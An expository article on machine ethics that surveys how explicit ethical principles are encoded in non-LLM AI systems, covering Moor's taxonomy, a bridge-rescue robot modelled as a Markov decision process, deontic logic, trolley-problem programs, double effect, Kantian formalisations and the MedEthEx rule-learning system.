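# Encoding explicit ethical principles in AI systems other than large language models

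## What it means to give a machine explicit principles

Machine ethics is research on building machines whose behaviour towards people is ethically acceptable. It draws on computer science and moral philosophy, and one of its oldest ideas is to put ethical principles into a machine as a separate part that people can read. This part may be a set of logical rules, a constraint on a system that learns, a filter that blocks some actions, or one of the costs that a planning program adds up. In each case, somebody has turned a principle, such as "do not harm people", into norms: obligations, prohibitions and permissions precise enough for a program to apply. Chatbots mostly get their values from training instead. Vishwanath and Slavkovik note in *Machine Ethics or AI Alignment?* (2025) that developers train chatbots on human ratings of their answers, which leaves no separate list of rules to consult.

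### Moor's four kinds of ethical machine

Much of the literature uses a classification that the philosopher James Moor published in 2006 and retold for general readers in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009). Its lowest category, the ethical impact agent, covers any machine whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not. A digital watch qualifies if it gets its owner to appointments on time. So do the robotic camel jockeys of Qatar, which reduced the exploitation of children as riders. Moor also imagines a program that stores years as two digits. Its impact turns from good to bad in 2000, when it starts comparing dates incorrectly, even though its code has not changed.

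Implicit ethical agents have ethical considerations built into their design, usually as safety or security features. For example, cockpit alarms warn pilots when they are too close to the ground or another aircraft, and a cash machine checks the balance and pays out the right amount. Zhong, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Machine Ethics*, point out that the cash machine's programmers made it handle transactions accurately without encoding honesty. Vice can be built in too, as in Moor's example of a computer that a virus has set up to send spam.

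An explicit ethical agent can identify and process ethical information across a variety of situations, and can find a reasonable resolution when principles conflict. Moor describes such a machine as acting from ethics and not merely according to it. Zhong and colleagues compare it to a chess program, which holds a representation of the board, works out which moves are legal and computes the next one. Moor's own example is the robots in Isaac Asimov's stories, which consult three laws before they act. Full ethical agents also have consciousness, intentionality and free will. The standard example is a normal adult human, and Moor thinks research can proceed without deciding whether a machine could ever become a full ethical agent.

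The distinction between implicit and explicit is less sharp than the labels suggest. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, give a workable test: a machine is explicitly ethical if its normative premises appear directly in its programming or reasoning. But a cash machine's daily withdrawal limit also appears directly in its code. The limit lacks generality because it fits one fixed situation, but generality comes in degrees. Moor allowed in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (2007) that the difference may sometimes be only a matter of degree and that an explicit agent might merely "act as if it had" general principles. Tolmeijer and colleagues add that Moor never defines an agent, so one can argue over whether an autopilot is one.

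The number of explicit agents therefore depends on the wording of the definition. In *Artificial intelligence as a moral agent*, Czyszczoń (2025) uses something like Moor's demanding version and concludes that most current applications, including self-driving cars and content filters, are implicit agents because designers hard-code their safety constraints. On that reading, explicit agents remain largely a research programme. Many more systems qualify under the test by inspection, which is practical because anyone with the source code can apply it.

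### Written in, learned, or both

Moor sorted machines by what is inside them, while Allen, Smit and Wallach's *Artificial morality* (2005) sorts them by where their ethics came from. In a top-down approach, people write the norms before the machine begins its task, often by formalising a theory from moral philosophy. *Adaptive reinforcement learning of multi-agent ethically-aligned behaviours* (2023) cites as examples Kant's categorical imperative and the doctrine of double effect, which permits some harms as side effects but never as means. In a bottom-up approach, the machine learns its behaviour from labelled examples or by trial and error.

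Hybrid systems combine the top-down and bottom-up approaches, though writers disagree about how. In *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017), Charisi, Dennis and colleagues describe a hybrid agent as one that starts with rules or values and then modifies them. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) describes a machine that learns some of the information an ethical theory needs, such as how good each outcome is, and then applies the theory top-down. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020), which concerns software that matches donors with patients, members of the public first identify which features of a case matter morally. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that whether a system counts as bottom-up or hybrid can depend on who classifies it.

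Neither division determines the other. A program that learns a rule from judged cases is bottom-up in origin, but it is also explicit in form if anyone can read the rule. For some purposes, readability matters more than origin. According to *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, the established techniques for verifying programs also work on norms that a hybrid system has learned, provided it stores them explicitly.

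### A robot at a bridge

*Acting for the Right Reasons* (Baum, Dargasz and colleagues, 2024) introduces a small simulated world that illustrates how this works, and *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025) develops it further. The world is a grid of squares, with land to the north and south, water between them and one narrow bridge across. A robot starts on the northern shore and has to deliver a package to a square on the southern shore as fast as possible. People wander about, and those on the bridge may fall off by chance. If the robot moves onto a bridge square where someone is standing, that person falls into the water. People in the water can't get out alone, and they drown after a certain time unless the robot comes alongside and pulls them out.

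Engineers usually describe such a problem as a Markov decision process, or MDP. Its ingredients are these:

- A state is a description of the world at one moment: here, the robot's square and, for each person, a position and the time they can still stay afloat.
- An action is something the robot can do in a single step. It can move north, east, south or west, stay where it is, or pull out a person in a neighbouring water square.
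- The transition probability P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. The model needs probabilities because people wander and fall unpredictably.
- The reward R(s, a, s′) is a number that the robot receives after each such step. For the bare delivery task it is 1 on arrival and 0 otherwise.

A full definition also includes the probability of starting in each state and a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1. A policy assigns an action to every state in the model. Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error to maximize the expected discounted total reward, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + ….

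Discounting makes the robot hurry. With γ = 0.99, the value Dargasz suggests, a delivery on the tenth step is worth 0.99⁹, or about 0.91, at the start, and a delivery on the thirtieth is worth about 0.75. Suppose someone is drowning and a rescue would take twenty extra steps. If the reward covers only the delivery, the rescue lowers the discounted reward by about 0.17 and adds nothing to it, so the best policy leaves the person in the water. The same policy walks into anyone blocking the bridge whenever waiting would take longer.

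The designers add ethics by attaching labels to states. Label B means that a person is on the bridge, and the robot is then prohibited from pushing them. Label D means that a person is drowning, and the robot is then obliged to rescue them. A single step onto the wrong square violates the prohibition, but the robot can obey it while continuing its delivery. To fulfil the obligation, the robot must interrupt the delivery and make a series of moves.

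Often the robot can satisfy both. They conflict when the person on the bridge blocks the robot's way to the person in the water, because waiting risks a drowning and going ahead risks a push. Dargasz observes that intuitions about this case depend on how likely a push is, how severe the harm from it would be, and how likely the robot is to arrive in time if it waits. Even when these factors are fixed, ethical theories give different answers. Baum and colleagues leave open which act is right and require only that good reasons support whatever the robot does. In their illustrative rule set, rescuing outranks waiting.

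### Where the principle can sit

The same two norms can enter this robot at several points, and the choice affects who decides the hard case and how visibly.

The most literal option is a set of rules that derive a verdict. One rule leads from D to "rescue", another leads from B to "wait", and a ranking puts the first above the second. The program reads the labels, collects the rules that apply, discards any that a higher-ranking rule overrides, and outputs what the robot ought to do. Such rules are called defeasible because they hold by default but give way to stronger ones. Anyone who disagrees with the ranking can find it and reverse it.

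A designer can instead put the principle into the reward. Dargasz gives a simple version that adds a moral term to the delivery reward: −1 when a person is pushed into the water, +1 when all persons are rescued, and 0 otherwise. Suppose that, in the conflict, the robot could knock one person off the bridge and reach the water in time to pull both people out ten steps later. The moral term would total −1 + 0.99¹⁰, or roughly −0.1. If the robot waits and the first person drowns, it totals 0. The moral term therefore favors letting someone die. This ranking comes entirely from discounting, and no line of the program contains it. Different numbers could reverse the ranking, and that wouldn't be written in the program either.

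Limits on policies keep the moral quantities out of the reward. The designer leaves the reward for delivery unchanged, counts pushes and drownings separately, and caps each total. Training must then find the best policy within the caps. Setting both caps at zero, as Dargasz warns, may leave the robot with no permissible action in the conflict. Capping pushes at zero and drownings at one gives priority to avoiding the harm that the robot would itself cause.

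A filter on actions works when the system chooses what to do. It is a kind of governor, a separate component that checks the actions another component proposes. If a person is standing on the next bridge square, the filter rules out stepping there, even if the trained policy would choose that step. These options can also be combined. Baum and colleagues use ranked rules to work out the duties and then build the filter from the result.

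The last place is the cost function of a planner, a program that uses a model of the world to compare possible courses of action before the machine moves. Designers assign a penalty to each violation, and the planner looks for the course with the lowest total penalty. Zhong and colleagues describe a scheme for self-driving cars in which the penalty depends on the vehicle's role, so that an ambulance with a dying patient on board may run a red light. On the bridge, a high penalty for entering an occupied square would make the planner wait unless the penalty for waiting was higher.

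### Three questions inside "does it work?"

The question of whether a robot's rules work combines three separate questions, and a good answer to one does little to answer the other two.

One question is whether the formal specification expresses the principle that people had in mind. Asimov's First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. Moor notes that if robots obeyed this law thoroughly, those meant to serve their owners might have to roam the world preventing harm to strangers, and a robot assistant might obstruct its owner's plans because most plans carry some risk. Smaller mismatches are easy to produce. "If a person is on the bridge, wait" is not the same norm as "do not push anyone off the bridge", because a robot following the first will wait even when the person is in nobody's way.

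Grounding is the link between the symbols and the world. In the simulation, the labels B and D come with the state and are always correct. A physical robot would have to derive them from cameras and other sensors. Charisi and colleagues note that there are many ways to turn continuous sensor values into discrete propositions. A detector might mistake a swimmer for a drowning person, or miss someone in a dark coat at dusk. The robot would then apply the rules correctly to false premises, and inspecting the rules would not reveal the error.

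Compliance means that behaviour matches the specification. Dargasz separates compliance from the quality of the reasoning: an agent's actions are morally justifiable only if it has a comprehensive set of reasons in a plausible order and its conduct follows from them. A robot can correctly conclude that it should rescue someone and still fail because its policy never learned to reach the water in time. The opposite failure is harder to notice, because a robot that never meets anyone on the bridge has a perfect record of not pushing people, and would have the same record without the rule. To learn whether the rule governs the robot's conduct, one has to test situations in which obeying it means giving up something the robot would otherwise gain.

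### Why write principles down, and why not

The case for readable principles is largely that people can audit them in advance, sometimes prove things about them, correct them locally, and dispute them in definite terms. Charisi and colleagues stress that designers of a symbolic system choose its ethical theory before deployment and do not change it afterwards, which leaves time for careful thought and verification. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* notes that programs that reason with symbols have a long history of being verified, while guarantees for purely learned behaviour are probabilistic and depend on strong assumptions. If a robot ignores a drowning person, a supervisor can name the reason it missed, and the program of Baum and colleagues adds the corresponding rule. Moor thinks that, because humans disagree about ethics, a machine's justifications are better evidence of its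 competence than how often it matches human verdicts.

The first doubts about explicit principles concern how to write them. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* objects that a top-down designer must first choose a moral theory, and that such theories are too vague to implement directly. Charisi and colleagues, who are sympathetic to symbolic methods, concede that a machine can represent an abstract guideline only if it is restricted to one interpretation, preferably a clear one. Vishwanath and Slavkovik say that rules also cannot account for every scenario. This is the main attraction of learned values, since a system trained on many cases may respond sensibly to one that no rule-writer foresaw. However, they say that learning values brings a loss of control over what the agent learns.

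Much of this disagreement depends on how many of the relevant situations designers can list beforehand. Charisi and colleagues recommend symbolic methods for limited domains with predictable contexts. The bridge is a very limited domain, with six actions and two morally relevant facts. A city street is less limited, so the argument for learning at least part of the ethics is much stronger there.

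## Writing principles as logic and deriving verdicts from them

The robot at the bridge has only two norms, both short enough to write as formulas. The notation comes from deontic logic, the logic of obligation, prohibition and permission, which the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright founded in its modern form in 1951. The standard version has one basic operator, O. OA means that A is obligatory, and O¬A means that A is prohibited, because not-A is obligatory. PA means that A is permitted, and it holds whenever O¬A does not.

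Logicians usually interpret these formulas through possible worlds. OA is true if A holds in every ideal world, meaning every world in which people fulfil all their duties. The system's distribution law, as stated in Stenseke's *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023), is O(A → B) → (OA → OB). Under this law, if A is obligatory and it is obligatory that B holds whenever A does, then B is obligatory too. The consistency law, OA → ¬O¬A, means that there can't be both a duty to do something and a duty not to do it.

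### What to do after breaking a duty

In 1963 Roderick Chisholm published a puzzle made of four ordinary sentences:

- Jones ought to go and help his neighbours.
- It ought to be that if Jones goes, he tells them he is coming.
- If Jones does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
- Jones does not go.

The sentences don't contradict each other, and none of them follows from the rest. If g stands for going and t for telling, the natural translation is Og, O(g → t), ¬g → O¬t and ¬g. By Distribution, Og and O(g → t) yield Ot. But ¬g and ¬g → O¬t yield O¬t, which together with Ot contradicts Consistency. In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, so a program that reasoned this way could derive that every action is obligatory.

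Formalizing the conditionals differently does not help. Writing "it ought to be that if Jones goes, he tells them" as g → Ot makes it follow from the fact that he stays at home, because classical logic counts any conditional with a false "if" part as true. Writing "if Jones does not go, he ought not to tell them" as O(¬g → ¬t) makes it follow from Og alone, and its opposite, O(¬g → t), follows from Og too.

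But ideal worlds contain no broken duties, so they don't show what someone should do after breaking one. Machines need that guidance. For example, a robot that has failed to reach a drowning person in time should still call for help. The conflict on the bridge causes a similar failure more directly, because a duty to rescue and a duty to wait violate Consistency whenever the robot cannot do both.

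One remedy is an obligation operator that takes two arguments. O(B | A) means that B holds in the best of the worlds where A is true. Chisholm's third sentence becomes O(¬t | ¬g), which applies only to worlds where Jones stays at home, so it no longer conflicts with O(t | g). In *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017) use an operator of this general kind, which ties each obligation to a situation, and report that it prevents the standard contradictions.

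Other researchers gave up the idea that norms are true or false. Stenseke traces this to a dilemma that Jørgen Jørgensen posed in 1937. In a valid argument, true premises guarantee a true conclusion, but a command such as "love your neighbour" seems to be neither true nor false. Input/output logic therefore treats a norm as a pair (x, y), with the fact x as input and the obligation y as output. Defeasible systems, including John Horty's prioritized default logic, use ranked rules like those for the bridge.

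### From a scene to a permitted action

Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2015), in *Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming*, wrote a program that derives a verdict from a description of a scene. They used the trolley problem, which the philosopher Philippa Foot introduced in 1967. A runaway train is heading for five workmen, and an agent can pull a switch that sends it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In another version, the agent can instead stop the train by pushing an onlooker off a bridge into its path, which will kill the onlooker. Most people accept pulling the switch but reject pushing the onlooker, although each action kills one person and saves five.

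The program uses answer set programming. The programmer writes rules, each with a head that holds whenever its body does. A body can include "not p", which counts as true when the program cannot derive p. A solver then searches for answer sets, which are minimal collections of statements that satisfy all the rules. A rule without a head eliminates any answer set in which its body holds. New information can overturn earlier conclusions. For example, a program can infer that a bird flies and drop the inference once somebody adds that the bird is a penguin. Berreby and colleagues chose this kind of logic because moral judgements also change as people learn more about a case.

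The event calculus, which Robert Kowalski and Marek Sergot introduced in 1986, adds time to the logic. It describes the world with fluents, which are facts that can change, such as whether a person is alive. Events start fluents, which normally last until another event ends them. Berreby and colleagues add automatic events, which occur without any action by the agent as soon as their preconditions hold.

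The description of the scene contains no ethical principles. The train starts on section 0 of the main track, the five workmen are on section 4, one person is on section 3 of the side track, and the onlooker is on the bridge. A train on one section rolls to the next. If it shares a section with people, a crash occurs, which takes priority over rolling. The crash makes the fluent "alive" false for those people and removes the train from the track. The switch moves the train from section 0 of the main track to section 0 of the side track.

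A second set of rules identifies causes. An event causes the fluents it starts, a fluent causes the events it enables, and the rules link these steps into chains. One event prevents another if it removes something the other depended on, the other's remaining preconditions were in place, and the other never happens. The program's definition of causing does not depend on whether the result would have occurred anyway, so if Suzy's stone shatters a bottle that Billy would otherwise have hit, she still caused it to break.

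The moral rules apply only after that. An event is undesirable if it violates a right, which in this scene is the right to life. An action is impermissible if it causes an undesirable event that brings about something desirable or prevents something undesirable, because the harm is then a means to an end. Other rules compare how many people are affected.

Finally, the solver must choose exactly one action, switch or push, and a headless rule discards any answer set in which the chosen action is impermissible. In the only remaining answer set, the agent pulls the switch, the train rolls down the side track and hits the one person at time 4, and the list records that the switch prevented the crash with the five. Berreby and colleagues disabled the headless rule to inspect the push. The train then hits the onlooker at time 2, and the list records that this crash prevents the crash with the five,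 which makes the push impermissible. If the larger group is on the side track, the switch becomes impermissible too. The program offers no option of doing nothing, so its verdict covers only the switch and the push.

An earlier trolley program by Luís Moniz Pereira and Ari Saptawijaya reached similar verdicts, but the programmers had labelled in advance whether each killing was intentional. Berreby and colleagues object that these labels contain the moral judgement the program is supposed to produce, and that every new case would need its own labels.

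### Double effect, clause by clause

The rule against harm as a means comes from the doctrine of double effect. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord formalise the doctrine for an agent a who performs an action at time t. The program knows a set of formulas Γ (its background knowledge), looks ahead to a horizon H, and has a function μ that gives each fluent a utility at each moment. An action complies if it meets four conditions:

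- F1, no prohibition: Γ does not entail that a ought to refrain from the action.
- F2, proportion: Σ (Σ μ(f, y) − Σ μ(g, y)) > γ. The outer sum covers every moment y from t + 1 to H, f ranges over the fluents that the action starts, and g over those it ends. The threshold γ is a positive number.
- F3, intention: a intends at least one good effect and no bad effect.
- F4, means: no bad effect is a means to a good effect.

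A fifth condition requires the agent to prefer not being in the situation at all. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord leave this condition for future work because it involves difficult reasoning about what would be true in other circumstances.

To test F4, the program deletes from Γ every formula that mentions the people or objects involved in the bad effect. If the good effect no longer follows, the bad effect was a means to it. For example, throwing a stone is a means to breaking a window because the window stays whole without the stone.

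Their trolley cases have two people on the main track, a utility of −1 for each death, and a γ of 0.5. Flipping the switch and pushing the man off the bridge both satisfy F1, F2 and F3, but only the switch also satisfies F4 and therefore complies. The switch would still save the two people if the man on the side track were absent, whereas nothing would stop the trolley if the man on the bridge were absent. The program took 0.49 seconds to confirm that the switch satisfies F4 and 0.055 seconds to confirm that the push fails it, after simulations of about a second or less.

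F3 was a weaker test than it appears, because Govindarajulu and Bringsjord entered by hand an obligation to save the two people, and the program derived the agent's intention from it. They think that a checker generally needs access to a system's intentions as well as its utilities. Suppose two self-driving cars each have to hit either a dog or a person, and both hit the dog. If one has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so, only the other complies. On their account, no one can verify a system that reveals only its actions.

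HERA, a software library that Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel (2017) present in *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*, applies several principles, including utilitarianism and double effect, to one description of a scene. The description lists actions, background facts and consequences, with an equation for each consequence. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* sets out a version of double effect from Juno, a re-implementation of HERA. This version also needs a utility for each item and a list of intended consequences. It permits an action only if neither the action nor any intended consequence has negative utility, at least one intended consequence has positive utility, the total utility is positive, and no negative consequence is a but-for cause of a positive one. The program tests the last condition by setting the negative consequence to false, recomputing the equations and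 checking whether the positive one becomes false too.

This test changes variables, whereas Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's removes people, and the difference matters for the verdict on the push. Suppose a modeller writes that the push makes the train hit the man, and that the hit stops the train and kills him. If only the death has negative utility, the push passes, because setting "the man dies" to false leaves the train stopped, so his death is not a means to anything. If the hit has negative utility, the push fails. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness, and in HERA the modeller who writes the equations has to settle it.

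### Utilitarian and Kantian verdicts

Act utilitarianism is simpler to encode. A program adds up the utilities of each action's consequences and permits only an action with the highest total. If every death counts the same and the alternative is to let five people die, both the switch and the push are obligatory.

Lindner and Bentzen (2018), in *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*, added a Kantian principle to HERA. Kant's formula requires people to treat humanity always as an end and never merely as a means. Instead of using utilities, the model lists each action's goals and records what affects whom, positively or negatively. An action treats a person as an end if at least one of its goals affects that person positively and none affects them negatively. If an action treats someone as a means, it must also treat them as an end.

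"Means" has two readings. On the narrow reading, an action treats people as means if it affects them through something that causes one of its goals. On the broad reading, it treats them as means if any of its direct consequences affects them. The man on the side track is not a means on the narrow reading, since the five would be saved even if he survived. He is a means on the broad reading, and pulling the switch is impermissible because no goal benefits him. In the case where a man is pushed, the action is impermissible on both readings because the push affects him, serves the goal and does not benefit him.

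Two further cases from Lindner and Bentzen distinguish the principles in other ways. In the first, Bob gives Alice flowers only because her delight will please Celia. Nobody is harmed, but Bob uses Alice without making her happiness a goal. In the second, Bob has his own leg amputated to survive. Strict double effect rules this out because the harm is a means to his survival, but Bob is also the person who benefits.

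| Case | Act utilitarianism | Double effect | Kantian, narrow | Kantian, broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull the switch | permits | permits | permits | forbids |
| Push the man | permits | forbids | forbids | forbids |
| Flowers for Alice | permits | permits | forbids | forbids |
| Amputate to survive | permits | forbids | permits | permits |

The Kantian rule does not require rescues. If Bob walks past a drowning person, he uses nobody, so the rule permits him to walk past on either reading. Lindner and Bentzen therefore add a second principle, which requires the agent to choose a permitted action whose goals benefit the most people. The robot at the bridge would also need this second principle.

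The verdicts also depend on what counts as good. In *A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles* (2017), Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia compare three experimental treatments, each given to 100 patients. Alpha cures 15 and kills 20, Beta cures 30 and kills 25, and Gamma cures 50 and kills 30, but 30 of Gamma's cures depend on organs from the patients who died. When the program counts cures as good and deaths as bad, the balances are −5, +5 and +20. Act utilitarianism permits only Gamma. Double effect permits only Beta, because Alpha does more harm than good and Gamma uses deaths as a means to cure others.

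Berreby and colleagues then kept the treatments and principles the same but replaced this standard for a good outcome with respect for the right to life. Any outcome that does not kill a patient now counts as good, including having no effect. The balances become 60, 50 and 40, and act utilitarianism permits only Alpha. Double effect permits Alpha and Beta.

Their Kantian rule forbids all three treatments under both standards. It rejects any action with a consequence that involves people and is not the action's aim. Since the program records "no effect" as an event involving patients, the rule would reject even a harmless drug that failed to cure one person. The rule is stricter than anything in Lindner and Bentzen, although both works formalise the same sentence from Kant.

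In *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, Olson (2026) aims to avoid lists of moral rules. A program with the axiom "do not harm" would forbid a surgeon from cutting into a willing patient unless someone had added an exception. Olson instead formalises Kant's other well-known test, which is whether everyone could act on the same maxim (an action paired with a purpose). In one example, Karli plans to get travel money by promising to repay a friend, without intending to do so. The program replaces the names with variables to obtain a general law that everyone who wants travel money makes somebody a false promise. It then checks whether the action would still achieve its purpose in such a world. It would not, because nobody would believe the promise. The program needs no axiom against lying, but someone has to specify when people stop believing promises.

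### What a verdict costs to compute

For a single action, these checks are cheap. In a HERA model the program changes each consequence once and recomputes the rest, so the work grows only moderately with the size of the model. Plans of many steps are harder. Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019), in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, extended several principles from single actions to plans, and Stenseke reports the complexity results from their 2020 journal article:

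- Deontological principles that judge a plan's actions or its goals take linear time. Doubling the input roughly doubles the work.
- Principles based on avoiding harm are co-NP-complete. A violation is quick to confirm once someone points it out, but no known method can always establish quickly that there is none.
- Utilitarianism is PSPACE-complete, a class that computer scientists believe to be harder still. To approve a plan, a program has to know whether any other plan would have ended better.

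To show where the utilitarian difficulty comes from, Stenseke supposes that a perfect oracle supplies the value of any plan. Finding the best single action then takes one query per action. If actions can be combined, four actions give 15 combinations, or 64 if order matters, and thirty give more than a billion even if order is ignored. Real programs have no oracle and must also predict the outcomes. Exact inference in the probabilistic networks commonly used for this is itself intractable in general.

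The choice of logic also affects how hard verdicts are to compute. Stenseke cites a defeasible deontic logic that runs in polynomial time, the usual standard for tractability, but it can express only simple statements and their negations. Input/output logic is intractable in the worst case. For a fragment of one logic of agency, no algorithm can decide every question. The same is true of first-order logic, which Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's system builds on, and they expect efficiency problems. Their trolley cases finished in about a second partly because each had fewer than 40 formulas.

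Rules appear to need little computation partly because the count leaves out work done beforehand. A rule of the form "if X, do Y" takes almost no time to apply, as Stenseke observes, but only if the machine recognises X correctly and Y is right in every instance of X. Somebody must already have ensured both. Under the golden rule, for example, a machine can quickly check whether its own preferences would allow others to treat it in a certain way. Checking everybody else's preferences multiplies the steps only by the number of people, but the machine then needs information about what all of them prefer.

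### What a verdict depends on

This method gives a derivation with each verdict. Anyone who disputes the ban on pushing can trace it to the statement that one crash prevented the other, the lines of the scene from which that statement follows, and the rule that makes the statement decisive.

The same openness lets a reader find errors in the scene, because the output lists every event. In the published output for the switch, the train also rolls forward on the main track at the moment the switch diverts it, so under the program's rules it is on both tracks for one time step. It goes no further along the main track only because the program allows one automatic event at a time. In this case the error does not affect the verdict.

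Some errors do change the verdict. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* describes a smart home, running on Juno, that used double effect to decide what to do about a fire at night. Its developers assigned a utility of 10 to the occupants' safety and −1 to having the lights on, because lights use electricity. They expected the house to turn on the lights and start an evacuation, but it rejected that plan. The occupants needed the lights to see their way out, so a negative consequence was the means to a positive one. The clause on means forbids this even when the harm is small and the total utility is well above zero, as it was here.

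Each line of that model looked reasonable, and the program applied the doctrine correctly. The developers cite the case as evidence against the view that a system is safe once stakeholders have approved its values, since people who approved this one could easily have missed the consequence. They disagreed for some time about how to repair the model, but now lean towards treating the use of electricity as a separate effect of the lights being on. The lights would then no longer count as a harmful means of reaching safety, and the evacuation could go ahead without changing the doctrine or the cost of electricity.

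## Learning readable principles from judged cases

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, start from cases in which ethicists agree on the right action, whereas the smart home's developers started from a doctrine and discovered later what it implied. The Andersons use a program to search for a readable rule that reproduces the ethicists' verdicts.

The Andersons use duties proposed by the philosopher W. D. Ross, who argued in 1930 that morality has no single supreme principle. Ross listed seven: to keep promises (fidelity), make amends for wrongs (reparation), return favours (gratitude), treat people as they deserve (justice), do good (beneficence), avoid harm (nonmaleficence) and develop one's own talents (self-improvement). These duties are prima facie, meaning that they are defeasible, like the robot's rules at the bridge.

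Ross offered only intuition for deciding which duty is stronger in a particular case. Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, object that this lets people justify whatever they feel like doing by declaring the duty that supports it the most important. Before turning to Ross, they had written a utilitarian program, Jeremy, which rated each person's pleasure from −2 to 2, multiplied the rating by a likelihood of 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2, and added up the products. They gave up utilitarianism because it can justify killing one person to save five, but they kept scoring actions. To settle conflicts between duties, they drew on John Rawls's method of moving back and forth between principles and judgements about cases, revising the principles where the two conflict.

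### Scoring a refusal of treatment

Their first learning system, MedEthEx, handles one kind of dilemma, in which a competent adult patient has refused a treatment that a health worker recommended. The worker can accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. The relevant duties are nonmaleficence, beneficence and respect for the patient's autonomy. The last comes from a standard textbook of medical ethics by Tom Beauchamp and James Childress.

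Each action gets a score for each duty, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for maximal satisfaction. Trying again always scores −1 on autonomy. Accepting the decision scores +2 if the worker believes it is fully autonomous, and +1 otherwise. A fully autonomous decision requires enough understanding of the medical situation. It must also be sufficiently free of outside pressures, such as a lack of money, and inner ones, such as pain or an irrational fear.

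In one case, a patient refuses an antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs and will probably die of an infection without it. Trying again to persuade the patient scores (+2, +2, −1) for nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy, and accepting the refusal scores (−2, −2, +2). The right action is to accept, because the decision is fully autonomous and concerns the patient's own body. The program represents the case by subtracting the worse action's scores from the better action's, which gives (−2 − 2, −2 − 2, 2 − (−1)), or (−4, −4, 3).

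Anderson and colleagues took their verdicts from a book by Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and from the project's own ethicist. They trained MedEthEx on four cases:

| What the patient refuses, and why | Right action | Nonmaleficence | Beneficence | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life-saving antibiotic, for religious reasons | Accept | −4 | −4 | +3 |
| Relief of minor symptoms, because of a false rumour | Accept | 0 | −2 | +2 |
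| Chemotherapy that would add a few months, in denial of the cancer | Try again | +2 | +2 | −2 |
| Simple surgery that could transform the patient's life, because of depression | Try again | 0 | +4 | −2 |

Reversing the signs in a row gives a negative example, which the rule must exclude. For instance, (4, 4, −3) represents the claim that trying again is better in the antibiotic case.

### From four verdicts to a rule

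The trolley programs reason from rules to verdicts, whereas inductive logic programming constructs logical theories from examples and background knowledge (*Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming*, 2019). In MedEthEx, the theory is a set of clauses, each of which sets a minimum for each of the three differences. One action is preferable to another if the differences between them meet every minimum in at least one clause.

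The search begins with the most general clause possible. Every minimum is −4, so the clause accepts all the examples, including the negative ones. The program then raises the minimums until the clause accepts no negative example. If this also shuts out a positive example, the program adds another clause to cover it. The four cases produced four clauses:

- Clause 1: autonomy at least 3.
- Clause 2: nonmaleficence at least −1, beneficence at least −3 and autonomy at least −1.
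- Clause 3: nonmaleficence at least 1 and autonomy at least −2.
- Clause 4: beneficence at least 3 and autonomy at least −2.

If a clause leaves out a duty, that duty can take any value. Suppose a patient believes a false rumour and refuses a drug that would prevent severe harm but bring no other benefit. The differences in favour of trying again are (4, 0, −2), which meet clause 3. The differences in favour of accepting are (−4, 0, 2), which meet no clause, so the worker should try again.

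The clauses reduce to the rule that a health worker should challenge a refusal if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would involve either any violation of nonmaleficence or a severe violation of beneficence. Fully autonomous refusals are excluded because trying again then has an autonomy difference of −3, which fails every clause. For other refusals the difference is −2, which only clauses 3 and 4 allow. One of these clauses concerns harm and the other a large benefit.

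With three levels of harm, three of benefit and two of autonomy, the dilemma has 18 possible cases, and the rule decides all of them. Some of these decisions follow safely from the four verdicts. The antibiotic case combines a fully autonomous refusal with the greatest possible harm and loss of benefit, so if accepting is right there, it should also be right in the eight milder cases. Clause 3 involves more guesswork, because it also covers refusals that would cause some harm but no loss of benefit, while the chemotherapy case involved both. Anderson and colleagues regard such extensions as provisional and would revise the clause if a counterexample were found.

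A simpler program that gave each duty a weight and added up the weighted scores could not reproduce these verdicts. Let a, b and c be the weights for nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy. The chemotherapy case requires 2a + 2b > 2c, so a + b must be greater than c. The antibiotic case requires 3c > 4a + 4b, so a + b must be less than ¾c. These can't both be true if autonomy has a positive weight. Clauses allow a threshold, so they can express the ethicists' view that harm to the patient no longer counts against accepting a refusal once the refusal is fully autonomous.

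The worker still has to judge whether a refusal has reached that threshold. MedEthEx provides questions to help with the scoring, but much of the moral difficulty in a real hospital is in answering them.

### From an adviser to a robot

MedEthEx gives advice that a person can ignore. The Andersons' next system, EthEl, applies the same rule to medication and acts on the result. A doctor enters when a dose is due, how much harm or lost benefit would follow from missing it, and how many hours it would take for that harm or loss to occur. The scores in favour of a reminder rise over time, and EthEl gives one once the rule favours it. If the patient keeps refusing, EthEl decides in the same way whether to notify the doctor. In Scientific American, the Andersons described a robot that uses such a principle to decide how often to give reminders.

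Hooker and Kim (2018), in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, discuss a drug that would only make the patient slightly more comfortable. They score notifying as (0, 1, −2) and not notifying as (0, −1, 2). Subtracting the first score from the second gives (0, −2, 4), which meets clause 1, so the system does not send a notification.

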